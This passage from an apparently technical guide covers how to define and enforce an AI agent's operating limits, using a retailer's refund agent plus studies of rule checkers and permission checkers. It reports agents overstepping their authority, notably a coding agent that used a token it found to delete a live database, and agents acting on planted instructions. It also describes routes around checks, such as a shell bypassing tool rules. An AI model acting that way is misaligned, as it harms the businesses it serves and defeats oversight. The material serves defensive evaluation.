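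Khoo and colleagues argue that rules for each tool would be too granular and soon out of date, because many tools do the same job and one tool can do many jobs. That is a good reason for an organisation with a hundred agents to sort them by capability, but capabilities are too coarse to define the domain of a single agent. For example, their definition of business transactions covers payments and reservations "within authorized limits", and the retailer still has to write down those limits.

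### What the definition must fix

A usable definition of the domain covers the tasks, the users and their authority, the languages and types of input, the data sources, the tools, the length of unattended operation, the state of connected systems, and the versions of the model and prompt. The retailer also has to know how to check whether a request complies with each of these conditions. Software can check some conditions exactly by comparing a recorded value with a limit, though the result is only as reliable as the record. It can only estimate whether a request meets others, so the retailer must measure how often it misses violations and how often it blocks requests that comply. The remaining conditions need a person's judgement.

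Tasks are the hardest part of the domain to check. Writing each one as an action on an object, such as refunding a returned item, helps because the action usually corresponds to a tool call that software can detect. Software can only estimate what the customer is asking for. In one case from IMDA's framework, the automation company Dayos scored every type of internal IT ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposal. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which include security changes and permission modifications. These tiers are sensible, but an employee who asks for access to a folder may be asking for a permission modification. Because the agent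 routes the tickets, its estimate of what the employee is asking for may decide whether a request lands in the safest tier or the riskiest.

If users sign in, software can check exactly which account they are using and what authority it has. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A table of accounts and the data each may access records this limit clearly, and testers can work directly from it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering did so with an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company, using seven accounts and four business areas. A tester would log in with access only to property data, then ask increasingly indirect questions about matters such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The limit applies to the account, not the person, because software cannot verify who is at the keyboard.

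Software can count messages and recognise file types exactly, but it has to estimate what language a message is in, especially when the message is short or mixes two languages. Length can also matter more than language. In a trial by Google and several Singapore agencies, an agent that operated a computer through screenshots handled prompts in various languages and formats well but struggled to reproduce long responses accurately. A limit on response length would have been more useful for that agent than a limit on language, and it is also easier to check.

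The domain needs to state the version of each data source as well as its name. Cyber Sierra built an agent that fills in security questionnaires, and found that it was prone to inaccurate answers when its knowledge base held several versions of a document, some of them expired. The company labelled each document with its version and expiry date so that the agent would use only current ones. A retailer that changed its returns policy last month has the same problem. Software can check which version of the policy the agent read, but only a person can decide whether the policy covers a case its writers never considered.

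Limits on tools are also exact if they specify more than the tool's name. As Khoo and colleagues point out, a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can let an agent read proposed changes and commit new code. The domain should therefore list each function and the permitted range of each argument. IMDA's framework describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, does this for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the official contribution rates, the caps and eligible categories for expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Payroll is an unusually easy domain to write because nearly all of the credential consists of numbers and lists. Someone or something must still decide whether a restaurant bill belongs to an eligible category.

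The retailer can limit how long the agent runs unattended or how many steps it takes, both of which software can count. Ten harmless lookups use up more of a plain step limit than one wrong payment, so actions that change something need a separate count. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, makes a similar distinction between reading files, which needs no approval, and editing them, for which permission lasts one session. The domain should also state whether the agent may start work on its own. At Bank of Singapore, the agents that draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth run only when a predefined workflow triggers them.

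The state of connected systems can be known exactly as long as those systems report it correctly. The payment service is either responding or not, and an order record carries the time of its last update. But a record can be out of date without showing it, for example when a kettle has reached the warehouse and nobody has scanned it. The retailer should therefore base its limit on the scan, which software can detect, and not on the kettle's arrival.

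Finally, software can compare the model's version label and the prompt's text with the approved ones, but new tests are needed to estimate whether a new version behaves like the old one. IMDA suggests that minor changes such as prompt refinements may need only a light review, while model updates may need a full one. However, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Adding "be generous with loyal customers" to the refund agent's prompt looks like a refinement, but it changes which refunds the agent pays. Any edit that changes the agent's scope deserves a full review.

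### Listing what is allowed or what is excluded

Whoever writes the definition must also decide how the agent handles requests the definition does not mention. If the definition lists permitted requests and omits a legitimate one, the agent refuses it, and the retailer learns of the gap when a customer complains. If the definition instead lists exclusions and omits a dangerous request, the agent carries it out, and the retailer may learn of the gap only from the damage. The person who accepts the risk can read everything she is approving in a list of permitted requests, but with a list of exclusions she approves anything that is not on it.

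The road standards allow both approaches. OpenODD offers restrictive and permissive modes, and under ISO's rule for zones, naming an area includes everything in it unless the author explicitly excludes it. That rule is reasonable for a port or a car park, because engineers can go there and see what it contains, but nobody can survey a zone like "order questions".

Under another ISO rule, an author who chooses a broad attribute also includes all its predefined subdivisions, even those not mentioned. A list of permitted requests can therefore let in too much. For example, a list that permits questions about orders also permits "Is the kettle I ordered safe to use?", which the retailer wanted to keep out. The retailer should permit narrower questions, such as where an order is and when it will arrive.

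Exclusions are still useful near the edge of the domain. One of Khoo and colleagues' fundamental requirements is that the system prompt define the agent's role, scope and "non-goals". Naming product advice as a non-goal also gives testers something specific to try. For agents that run code, Khoo and colleagues recommend a list of forbidden commands, presumably because there are too many legitimate ones to list. Such a list is weak protection on its own, since a different command can often produce the same result. They also require the code to run in an isolated environment with no network access by default.

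A list of permitted uses can start short. In October 2025, GovTech gave two coding assistants only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. In the next phase, it plans to admit developers from other agencies and then outside contractors, and to add approved tool connections gradually, beginning with the design program Figma. These limits apply to users, systems and tools, so GovTech could set them without classifying programmers' requests.

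### Why few business tasks have a countable limit

The task row is harder to write because language usually has no natural unit. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the unit is the number of coin flips. A language model reads about someone flipping a coin and determines whether heads or tails is on top. The domain consists of texts with at most two flips, so a text with three is out-of-domain.

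This limit on language is as definite as a speed limit. Flips come in whole numbers, and each one adds a step for the model to follow, so the count is a fair measure of difficulty. Testers can write texts with one, two, three or four flips and see where the answers start to go wrong. Software can count the flips reliably only if the texts follow a fixed pattern, because a sentence like "Anna flipped the coin and Ben undid it" describes two flips but contains the word "flipped" once.

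Most business tasks have no such quantity. Software can count the words, attachments or order numbers in a customer's message, but none of these counts separates a refund request from a request for safety advice. A request for safety advice can be as short as "Is it safe?", and a refund request may come at the end of a long complaint. Tasks that start from a form are an exception. For example, a company could set an exact limit by approving an agent for invoices of up to 20 lines.

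Mock and colleagues also give a non-numerical example, a cake recipe sent to a chatbot that deals with faulty internet connections. The recipe is clearly out-of-domain to anyone who knows the chatbot's purpose. A customer's question about whether her router is a fire risk is harder to classify, because it concerns a relevant product but not a connection fault. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to describe the possible inputs of a general-purpose model systematically. For a particular application, they ask developers to specify the permitted inputs but concede that this is often not trivial.

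The retailer can do some of the counting on actions instead of messages, by allowing one refund per conversation and capping the amount. These limits hold even if the agent misunderstands the customer.

### The refund agent's domain

The table below sets out a domain for the refund agent, with invented limits. Anything the table does not permit is out of domain and goes to staff. The domain is deliberately narrower than the returns policy, so a customer whose request falls outside the domain may still be entitled to a refund.

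| Row | Inside the domain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Say where an order is, what it contains, what it cost and when it will arrive. Refund an item that the customer no longer wants or that arrived damaged. No replacements, compensation or product advice. | Estimate, with a person's judgement in unclear cases |
| Customer | A signed-in account with a verified email address, for orders which that account paid for | Exact |
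| Language and input | Text in English or Polish, up to 20 messages, no images or files | Estimate for language, otherwise exact |
| Data sources | The order database and the current version of the returns policy | Exact |
| Order | Placed less than 30 days ago and paid for by card, gift card or both | Exact |
| Lookup tool | Reading this account's orders, without changing them | Exact |
| Refund tool | Up to the amount paid, to the original means of payment. Up to £500 per order if the warehouse has scanned the goods, and up to £50 if it has not. | Exact |
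| Unattended operation | Starts only when a customer writes. Up to ten tool calls and one refund per conversation. | Exact |
| Connected systems | Payment service responding, and order database unavailable for no more than two minutes | Exact |
| Versions | The model, prompt and tools named in the approval | Exact for the labels, estimate for behaviour |

Seven of the ten rows are exact. The refund limit follows the same pattern as the rule that the car must slow down in rain. It also makes up for the retailer being unable to check whether a kettle arrived cracked while it is still in the customer's kitchen. The £50 limit is the most the retailer is prepared to lose per order by taking the customer's word for it.

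### Five borderline requests

A customer wants to return a lamp that she ordered 34 days ago, and points out that it took three weeks to arrive. Her request is outside the domain because the 30 days in the order row run from the order date. If the retailer had written only "less than 30 days old", the agent could have counted from the delivery date and refunded her. Staff can still refund her if they think the delay was the retailer's fault.

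A man asks for a refund on a toaster that his wife bought. If he writes from his own account, the customer row excludes the request, however convincing his explanation. If he writes from his wife's account, the request passes, because the software checks the account and not the person using it. The refund tool row then limits the harm by allowing refunds only to the original payment method.

Another customer has returned a £300 coffee machine and a £280 mixer from separate orders, and the warehouse has scanned both. She asks for one refund, then opens a new conversation to ask for the other. Each request complies with every row, but the refunds total £580. The retailer may have thought of £500 as the most any customer could get from the agent, but the table has no row for a customer's total. Treating everything unlisted as out-of-domain doesn't help, because no row requires adding the two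 refunds together. The table is complete in ASAM's sense, even though nobody listed the customer's total as an attribute.

The fourth request comes from the customer whose £40 kettle arrived cracked and who asks the retailer to sort it out. She ordered it 12 days ago, and a refund would satisfy every exact row. The task row leaves the matter open, because she may want a new kettle, and replacements are a job for staff. A refund could therefore be within all the agent's limits and still not be what she wanted. (A later section covers what an agent can do when an instruction is unclear.)

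The last customer writes that her kettle smells of burning and she wants her money back, and asks whether she can use it until the courier comes. The refund may be in-domain, but answering her question would be product advice, which the task row excludes. The table has no rule on whether the agent may handle only part of a message. If it pays the refund and ignores the question, she may take the silence as permission to use the kettle. The retailer could add a rule that any message with an excluded part goes to staff as a whole, though this would give them more work. Software would still have to detect the excluded part, and the retailer has only an estimate of how reliably it would do so.

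## Enforcing limits on tools and actions

Actions are the easier half of the domain to enforce because ordinary code can check them without interpreting what a customer wrote. The refund agent can pay a customer only by calling the refund tool. The call includes the tool's name, an order number and an amount, and it comes from a conversation in which a particular account is signed in. The code can compare all of these with the domain before any money moves.

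### One refund call, from proposal to payment

Suppose the agent decides that the customer with the cracked £40 kettle wants her money back. It proposes the call refund(order 7714, £40). A checker, a program between the agent and its tools, holds the call while it looks up the facts.

The checker first confirms that the refund tool is on the approved list and that the amount is a positive number. It then confirms that the customer's account, taken from the login, matches the buyer's account in the order record. The order is 12 days old and she paid by card. The warehouse has not scanned the kettle, so the limit is £50. There are no earlier refunds on this order or in this conversation. Every condition holds, so the call runs. If one had failed, the checker could have blocked the call and told the agent why, or sent the case to a member of staff.

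Three of the retailer's rules might look like this in pseudocode:

```
RULE own_recent_order
  BEFORE refund(order, amount)
  IF order.paid_by is not login.account
     OR order.age_in_days >= 30
  THEN block and give the reason

RULE order_limit
  BEFORE refund(order, amount)
  limit = 500 if the warehouse has scanned the goods, otherwise 50
  IF order.already_refunded + amount > smaller of (limit, order.amount_paid)
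  THEN send to staff

RULE customer_limit
  BEFORE refund(order, amount)
  IF refunds to login.account in the last 30 days + amount > 500
  THEN send to staff
```

The first rule returns a reason because the agent may have copied the wrong order number and can try again. The third rule prevents a repeat of the case where one customer collected £580 in two conversations. It works only if all conversations share one record of refunds and the checker reads the total and reserves the new payment in a single step. Otherwise, the customer could open both conversations at once, and the checker would find a total of zero each time.

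None of the rules relies on the agent's claims. The checker looks in the database to see whether an email is verified, so the Salesforce engineer who typed "my very valid and very verified email" would not have passed the check.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a checker of this kind. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* describes a gateway outside the agent that intercepts tool calls and checks them against rules written in Cedar, a language for access permissions. Its sample rule lets a signed-in user with the role "refund-agent" use the refund tool for amounts under $200. The rule sets no condition on the order, so on its own it would allow a $150 refund for someone else's purchase. Before enforcing its rules, a company can run them in a mode that only logs the results. The product left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon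 Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

### AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small rule language for many kinds of agent. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the surroundings or the end of a task. The check is a set of conditions that must all hold before the rule intervenes. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask a person, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider. For example, if the agent proposes a bank transfer (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the check), the user must confirm the payment (the enforcement).

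AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule, so a set of rules works as a list of exclusions unless it includes a rule that blocks all other actions.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three agents. The first writes and runs Python programs. Given 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, it tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the programs turned out not to contain the faults that the instructions had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. They flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through timing.

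The 91% is a detection rate, because enforcement consisted of asking a person. The researchers filled that role themselves and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in each of ten categories. With rules, it carried out none of them, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent drove a car and obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the code agent took 25 seconds. Enforcement can take much longer if a person has to answer.

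Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so their results are good evidence that rules can stop hazards the rule writer knows about, but weak evidence about hazards nobody has listed. Rules written by OpenAI's older o1 model were less complete. In the household tests, 96% of the actions these rules stopped were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Another did not treat a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

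### How much of a policy fits into rules

A company's policy has a finite number of sentences, so researchers can count how many of them code can enforce. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* for symbolic guardrails, their term for checks that follow fixed logic and use no language model.

They began with 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Five had checkable rules that applied across tasks, and all five tested agents built for one kind of work. This supports writing the domain first, since requirements are much easier to list for an agent whose tasks and tools are fixed.

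Hong and colleagues then sorted the requirements for an airline's service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant, and found that code could enforce 93 of the 126, or 74%. They also ran each agent with and without the rules. The table gives their results with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Agent | Requirements code can enforce | Runs that broke one without the rules | Task success without and with the rules |
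|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20% (another 10% unclear) | 68% and 70% |
| Car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% and 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% and 67% |

Simple mechanisms were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Most were checks on a tool call's arguments, such as whether a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. The others included fixed confirmation steps and prewritten replies. The other five requirements, all medical, needed software that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

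The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral, some forbade the agent to make up information, some set the order in which it should ask for things, and some depended on common sense. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a weaker rule that code can enforce, which unlocks the compensation tool only when the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Under this rule, the agent could not compensate a customer who asks for "something for my trouble".

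With the rules switched on, violations necessarily fell to zero in every test, because the researchers used the same rules to block violations and to count them. The effect on task success is more informative, since many people expect such rules to make an agent less useful. Success rose in all three tests, although the airline gain was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message what was wrong and tries something permitted.

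The share would probably be below 74% for ordinary company policies, such as a retailer's returns policy that tells staff to be "reasonable". Hong and colleagues chose the airline and car benchmarks because their rules were checkable, and asked a language model to write much of the medical policy using verifiable rules. They also tested only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, mostly because the others needed clinical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for a drug.

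### When the rules are wrong

A consistent check can still be wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four checks in code to the same airline benchmark. Without them, 78% of the failures of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, were silent, meaning the booking database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The checks raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test showed almost the same gain. In a smaller test that was not repeated, the success rate of the newer GPT-5.2 rose from 61% to 72%.

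In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation the airline does not allow. Two older models handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. Reddy and colleagues argue that a better-worded prompt could not have helped, because the errors came from the customer's false information and not from ignorance of the rule.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) then compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The check on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A check on baggage blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were part of the correct solution, which shows that a deterministic check can still be wrong.

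Drafting the rules with a language model introduces other errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written airline and retail policies into rules, then used ordinary code to look for defects. They found that 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts named real tools but could not work. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. It also drafted a requirement that the customer give confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

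Once the software had repaired or rejected such drafts, the remaining rules cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66% to 3% for the airline and from 31% to 7% for the retailer. A well-formed rule can still block legitimate work, so Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations through the rules to find any that did. One rule would have blocked 96% of the calls to one tool in conversations where the agent had done its job properly.

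The refund retailer can use its own log in the same way. If it replays 1,000 refunds that staff have confirmed as correct and in-domain, and the new rules block 30, it can estimate a false-block rate of about 3% before any customer is affected. False blocks matter for safety as well as service. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a 2026 paper on generating such rules, warns from field testing that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch the protection off entirely.

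The retailer also has to decide whether a call should go through if the checker crashes. The checks that Reddy and colleagues built let it through, to avoid blocking legitimate work, while the system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) blocks it. Blocking is the better choice for refunds, since the retailer can apologise for a late refund more easily than it can recover a wrong one.

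Even correct rules go out of date as agents gain tools. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several coding agents that already use fixed rule engines, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 11 of the 14 production systems it surveys, developers set the rules before deployment. A list of permitted tools limits the harm from outdated rules, because a new tool stays blocked until somebody writes a rule for it.

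### Limits written only in the prompt

The retailer could instead use the system prompt to ask the agent not to refund more than £50 for goods the warehouse has not scanned. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It recommends such instructions for guiding an agent, but not for enforcing a policy that code could enforce. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the agents had the whole policy in their prompts, and GPT-5 still broke enforceable requirements in at least a fifth of its runs. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, the figure was 62%.

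In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live data despite written rules against destructive actions. The company, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental businesses and was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway, so it searched for an access token and used one it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

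The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, but the deletion plainly fell within the rule's purpose. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's later account of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane also writes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," and the incident does show that the written rules failed to stop the command.

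Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data. He complains that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab writes that tokens limited to a single project did exist, but admits that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave far more access than its purpose required.

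Some critics said that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The distinction makes little difference to a risk assessment, because the agent can use any credential it can read, whether or not the domain lists it.

Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. The delay protects customers from a mistaken deletion even when the token is too broad and the agent ignores its instructions.

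### Least privilege and broad tools

A token that could change only web domains would have made the agent's command fail, even if nobody had foreseen such a command. Such a token follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The credentials behind the refund agent's two tools should therefore allow only the lookups and refunds in its operational design domain, and the tools should keep those credentials where the agent cannot read them.

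In the medical test by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 broke enforceable requirements less often with narrower tools, even without rules to block its requests. It broke at least one in 39% of runs when it had two general tools that could send any request to the records system, and in 23% when it had eight tools, one for each type of request. Task success fell from 64% to 59% with the narrower tools alone, but reached 67% once the rules were added.

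A command shell, which runs any command the agent types, can let the agent bypass all of these limits. If the refund agent had a shell and could reach the payment service from it, it could write a script that pays a customer directly. The rules on the refund tool would not apply, because the agent would never call that tool. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes AWS's product as evaluating the traffic that passes through its gateways, so a script that bypassed those gateways would avoid its rules too. The retailer therefore has to close every other route to the payment service.

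If an agent does need a shell, the operating system can check what the agent's programs do. *ActPlane* (2026) describes such a system and gives the example of a git command that an agent hides in a script, which a check on tool calls would miss. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours. Such a system is useful for a coding agent, but the refund agent does not need a shell, and leaving it out takes less work and is safer.

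### What a permitted call can still get wrong

Several permitted calls can combine into a forbidden result. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email can email those records to a stranger, though each permission looks harmless by itself. Ten tools allow 1,000 possible sequences of three calls, so the retailer cannot review them all. It can more easily limit the combined result of the calls, such as the money a customer receives or the addresses that can receive data. These limits also have gaps, since the £500 customer limit in the pseudocode would not stop someone who spreads claims over three accounts.

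An agent can cause harm without calling a tool. If it tells a customer that her scorched kettle is safe to use, the checker has no tool call to block. Yu and colleagues exclude policies about what an agent may say from the scope of their system. Hong and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

A single tool call can also satisfy every rule and still be the wrong action. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on a banking agent while attackers hid instructions in the text it read. Over 288 trials, the rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in eight trials, the agent followed the attacker's instructions to pay someone the account holder had paid before, which the policy allowed.

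The refund agent can make this kind of mistake without an attacker, for instance by issuing a refund when the customer with the cracked kettle wanted a new one. Lowering the limit or narrowing the tool would not prevent that. Some developers use a second language model to judge whether a call matches what the user asked for, but that model has to interpret the same message.

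## When the user's request does not say what is allowed

A request usually states a goal but not which objects the agent may touch to reach it. Suppose a software engineer asks a coding agent to delete the stale files for a range of tickets (numbered records of work). Several people have worked on those tickets, and she hasn't said whose files she means. The agent's account can delete any of them, so a permissions check would find nothing wrong if it deleted a colleague's. The retailer has the same problem when a customer who ordered two lamps asks for a refund on "the lamp". Refunding either would satisfy every exact rule on the refund tool, but she meant only one.

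Both requests are within the operational design domain, but neither includes a scope statement, a sentence or rule that specifies which objects and actions the task covers. The domain can't supply one, because the scope depends on what one person wanted on one occasion.

Agency law has long distinguished between a goal and an authorisation. A person who acts for someone else must stay within the authority granted, even if overstepping does no damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them itself. The emails were only promotions, but she had asked for suggestions. Across 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning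 effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of work (23.5%) than under instructions planted by an attacker (17.6%), so keeping attackers out would leave most of the problem in place.

### How a permission checker reads a request

Coding agents used to require their users to approve each risky action, and users approved nearly all of them. Several products now offer a permission checker, a language model that decides in the user's place whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how one of them works. The checker receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision, or tool outputs, where an attacker might hide instructions. It is instructed to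 treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the checker should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to somebody else.

The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated a related remark as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

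In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same checker on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which an agent must cancel computing jobs, restart services, clean up stored files or delete branches (separate lines of work on a program's code). The checker's miss rate was 81.0%. One reason is that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached it, because Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without a check. Among the 160 actions it examined, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

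The two results can both be right, since the workloads were so different. Neither gives the miss rate for ordinary use, because Anthropic's figure comes from 52 hand-picked actions and AmPermBench contains only underspecified tasks.

### Three checkers on the same tasks

In November 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helped explain why the checkers miss so much. The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on AmPermBench's 128 operations tasks, plus 244 banking and messaging cases in which an attacker hid instructions in the text the agent reads, for a total of 1,116 runs.

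For each operations task, the benchmark's reference answer lists the objects the agent may change. An action that names any other object is out of scope. A miss is an out-of-scope action that the checker approved, and a false block is an authorised action that it stopped. Only the operations tasks provided evidence on misses. In the attack cases, the false-block rate was about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

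The table shows the results for the operations tasks. The last two columns come from a later experiment, in which the researchers sent the recorded actions to the checkers again without carrying them out.

| Product | Misses in the original runs | False blocks in the original runs | Misses when checked again | Misses with a scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
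| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 77 of 84 (92%) | 17 and 22 of 84 (20% and 26%, two runs) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |

In the original runs, the checkers hardly distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code's did slightly better, blocking 46% and 37%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Small differences between columns mean little, because the checkers are inconsistent. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in the original runs, then 10 and 16 of the same 24 when the researchers repeated the check.

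Switching to a stronger model from the same company did not solve the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They appeared to fall from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer every time Claude Code asked it for a reasoned decision, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In the attack cases, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

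Giving the models more information didn't help much either. Yang and colleagues built a single checking procedure and ran it with nine models. The miss rate was 58% when the models saw the request and the tool calls, 62% when they also saw the tool outputs, and 59% when the researchers added facts about each object, such as its owner. But false blocks fell from 25% to 16%.

This happened because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tool outputs. In the task about stale files, the reference answer allows the agent to act only on the user's own files, but the user never said so. Even when a checker is given the information that a file belongs to a colleague, it has no basis for protecting that file.

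The miss rate is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to accept the risk, even when nobody told the checker the rule, because the colleague loses his files either way. It is reasonable to object that counting such misses is unfair when the miss rate is used to measure the checker's skill.

### What a scope statement changes

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. For one clean-up task, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only files that were in the development environment, owned by the user alex, and part of the login component. It did not list the files, so the checker still had to work out which ones qualified.

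On the same recorded actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. They also blocked less legitimate work, with false-block rates falling from 42% to 2% for Claude Code, from 29% to 2% for Qwen Code and from 10% to 3% for Codex, though the change for Codex could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues' abstract attaches these miss rates to the 132 actions that broke unstated rules, but the counts in their results table (24, 84 and 35) add up to all 143. Based on the first of the two Codex runs, misses fell from 121 to 26 of 143. The difference between 132 and 143 is too small to affect the conclusion, but 143 is the right denominator for anyone who reuses the figures.

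Some of the remaining misses occurred because the models lacked facts they needed. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier search. In the common procedure, models that had the scope statement missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Across all tasks, the scope statement cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs, to which the models could then apply the scope rule, cut it to 2%.

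Other misses came from how the checker reached its decision. Codex's checker rates an action's authorisation and its risk separately. In one run with scope statements, it rated 30 actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 described the change as small, limited or reversible. A low authorisation rating should be enough to block an action, however small the change.

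Finally, the researchers had each agent redo the 128 tasks with the scope statements in place. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of these 384 runs. In the original runs, Claude Code had ended 13 tasks with out-of-scope changes still present, Codex 54 and Qwen Code 24. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often stopped early for other reasons.

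These reruns are evidence about the agents but not about the checkers, because no agent proposed an out-of-scope action for a checker to miss. They also don't show that such actions never happen. If the runs were independent, 128 clean runs per agent would put an upper bound of about 2.3% on each agent's rate of out-of-scope actions by the 3/n rule, but they are not independent because the tasks are variations on a small number of templates.

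A more serious limit is that Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements from the reference answers, so each one was complete and correct. An engineer in a hurry might name the owner and forget the component. They did not test incomplete statements, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with other models in *Intent Contracts*. They took 96 of the AmPermBench tasks and added a sentence that explained only which environment the user meant. In all the set-ups, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything still changed a wrong object.

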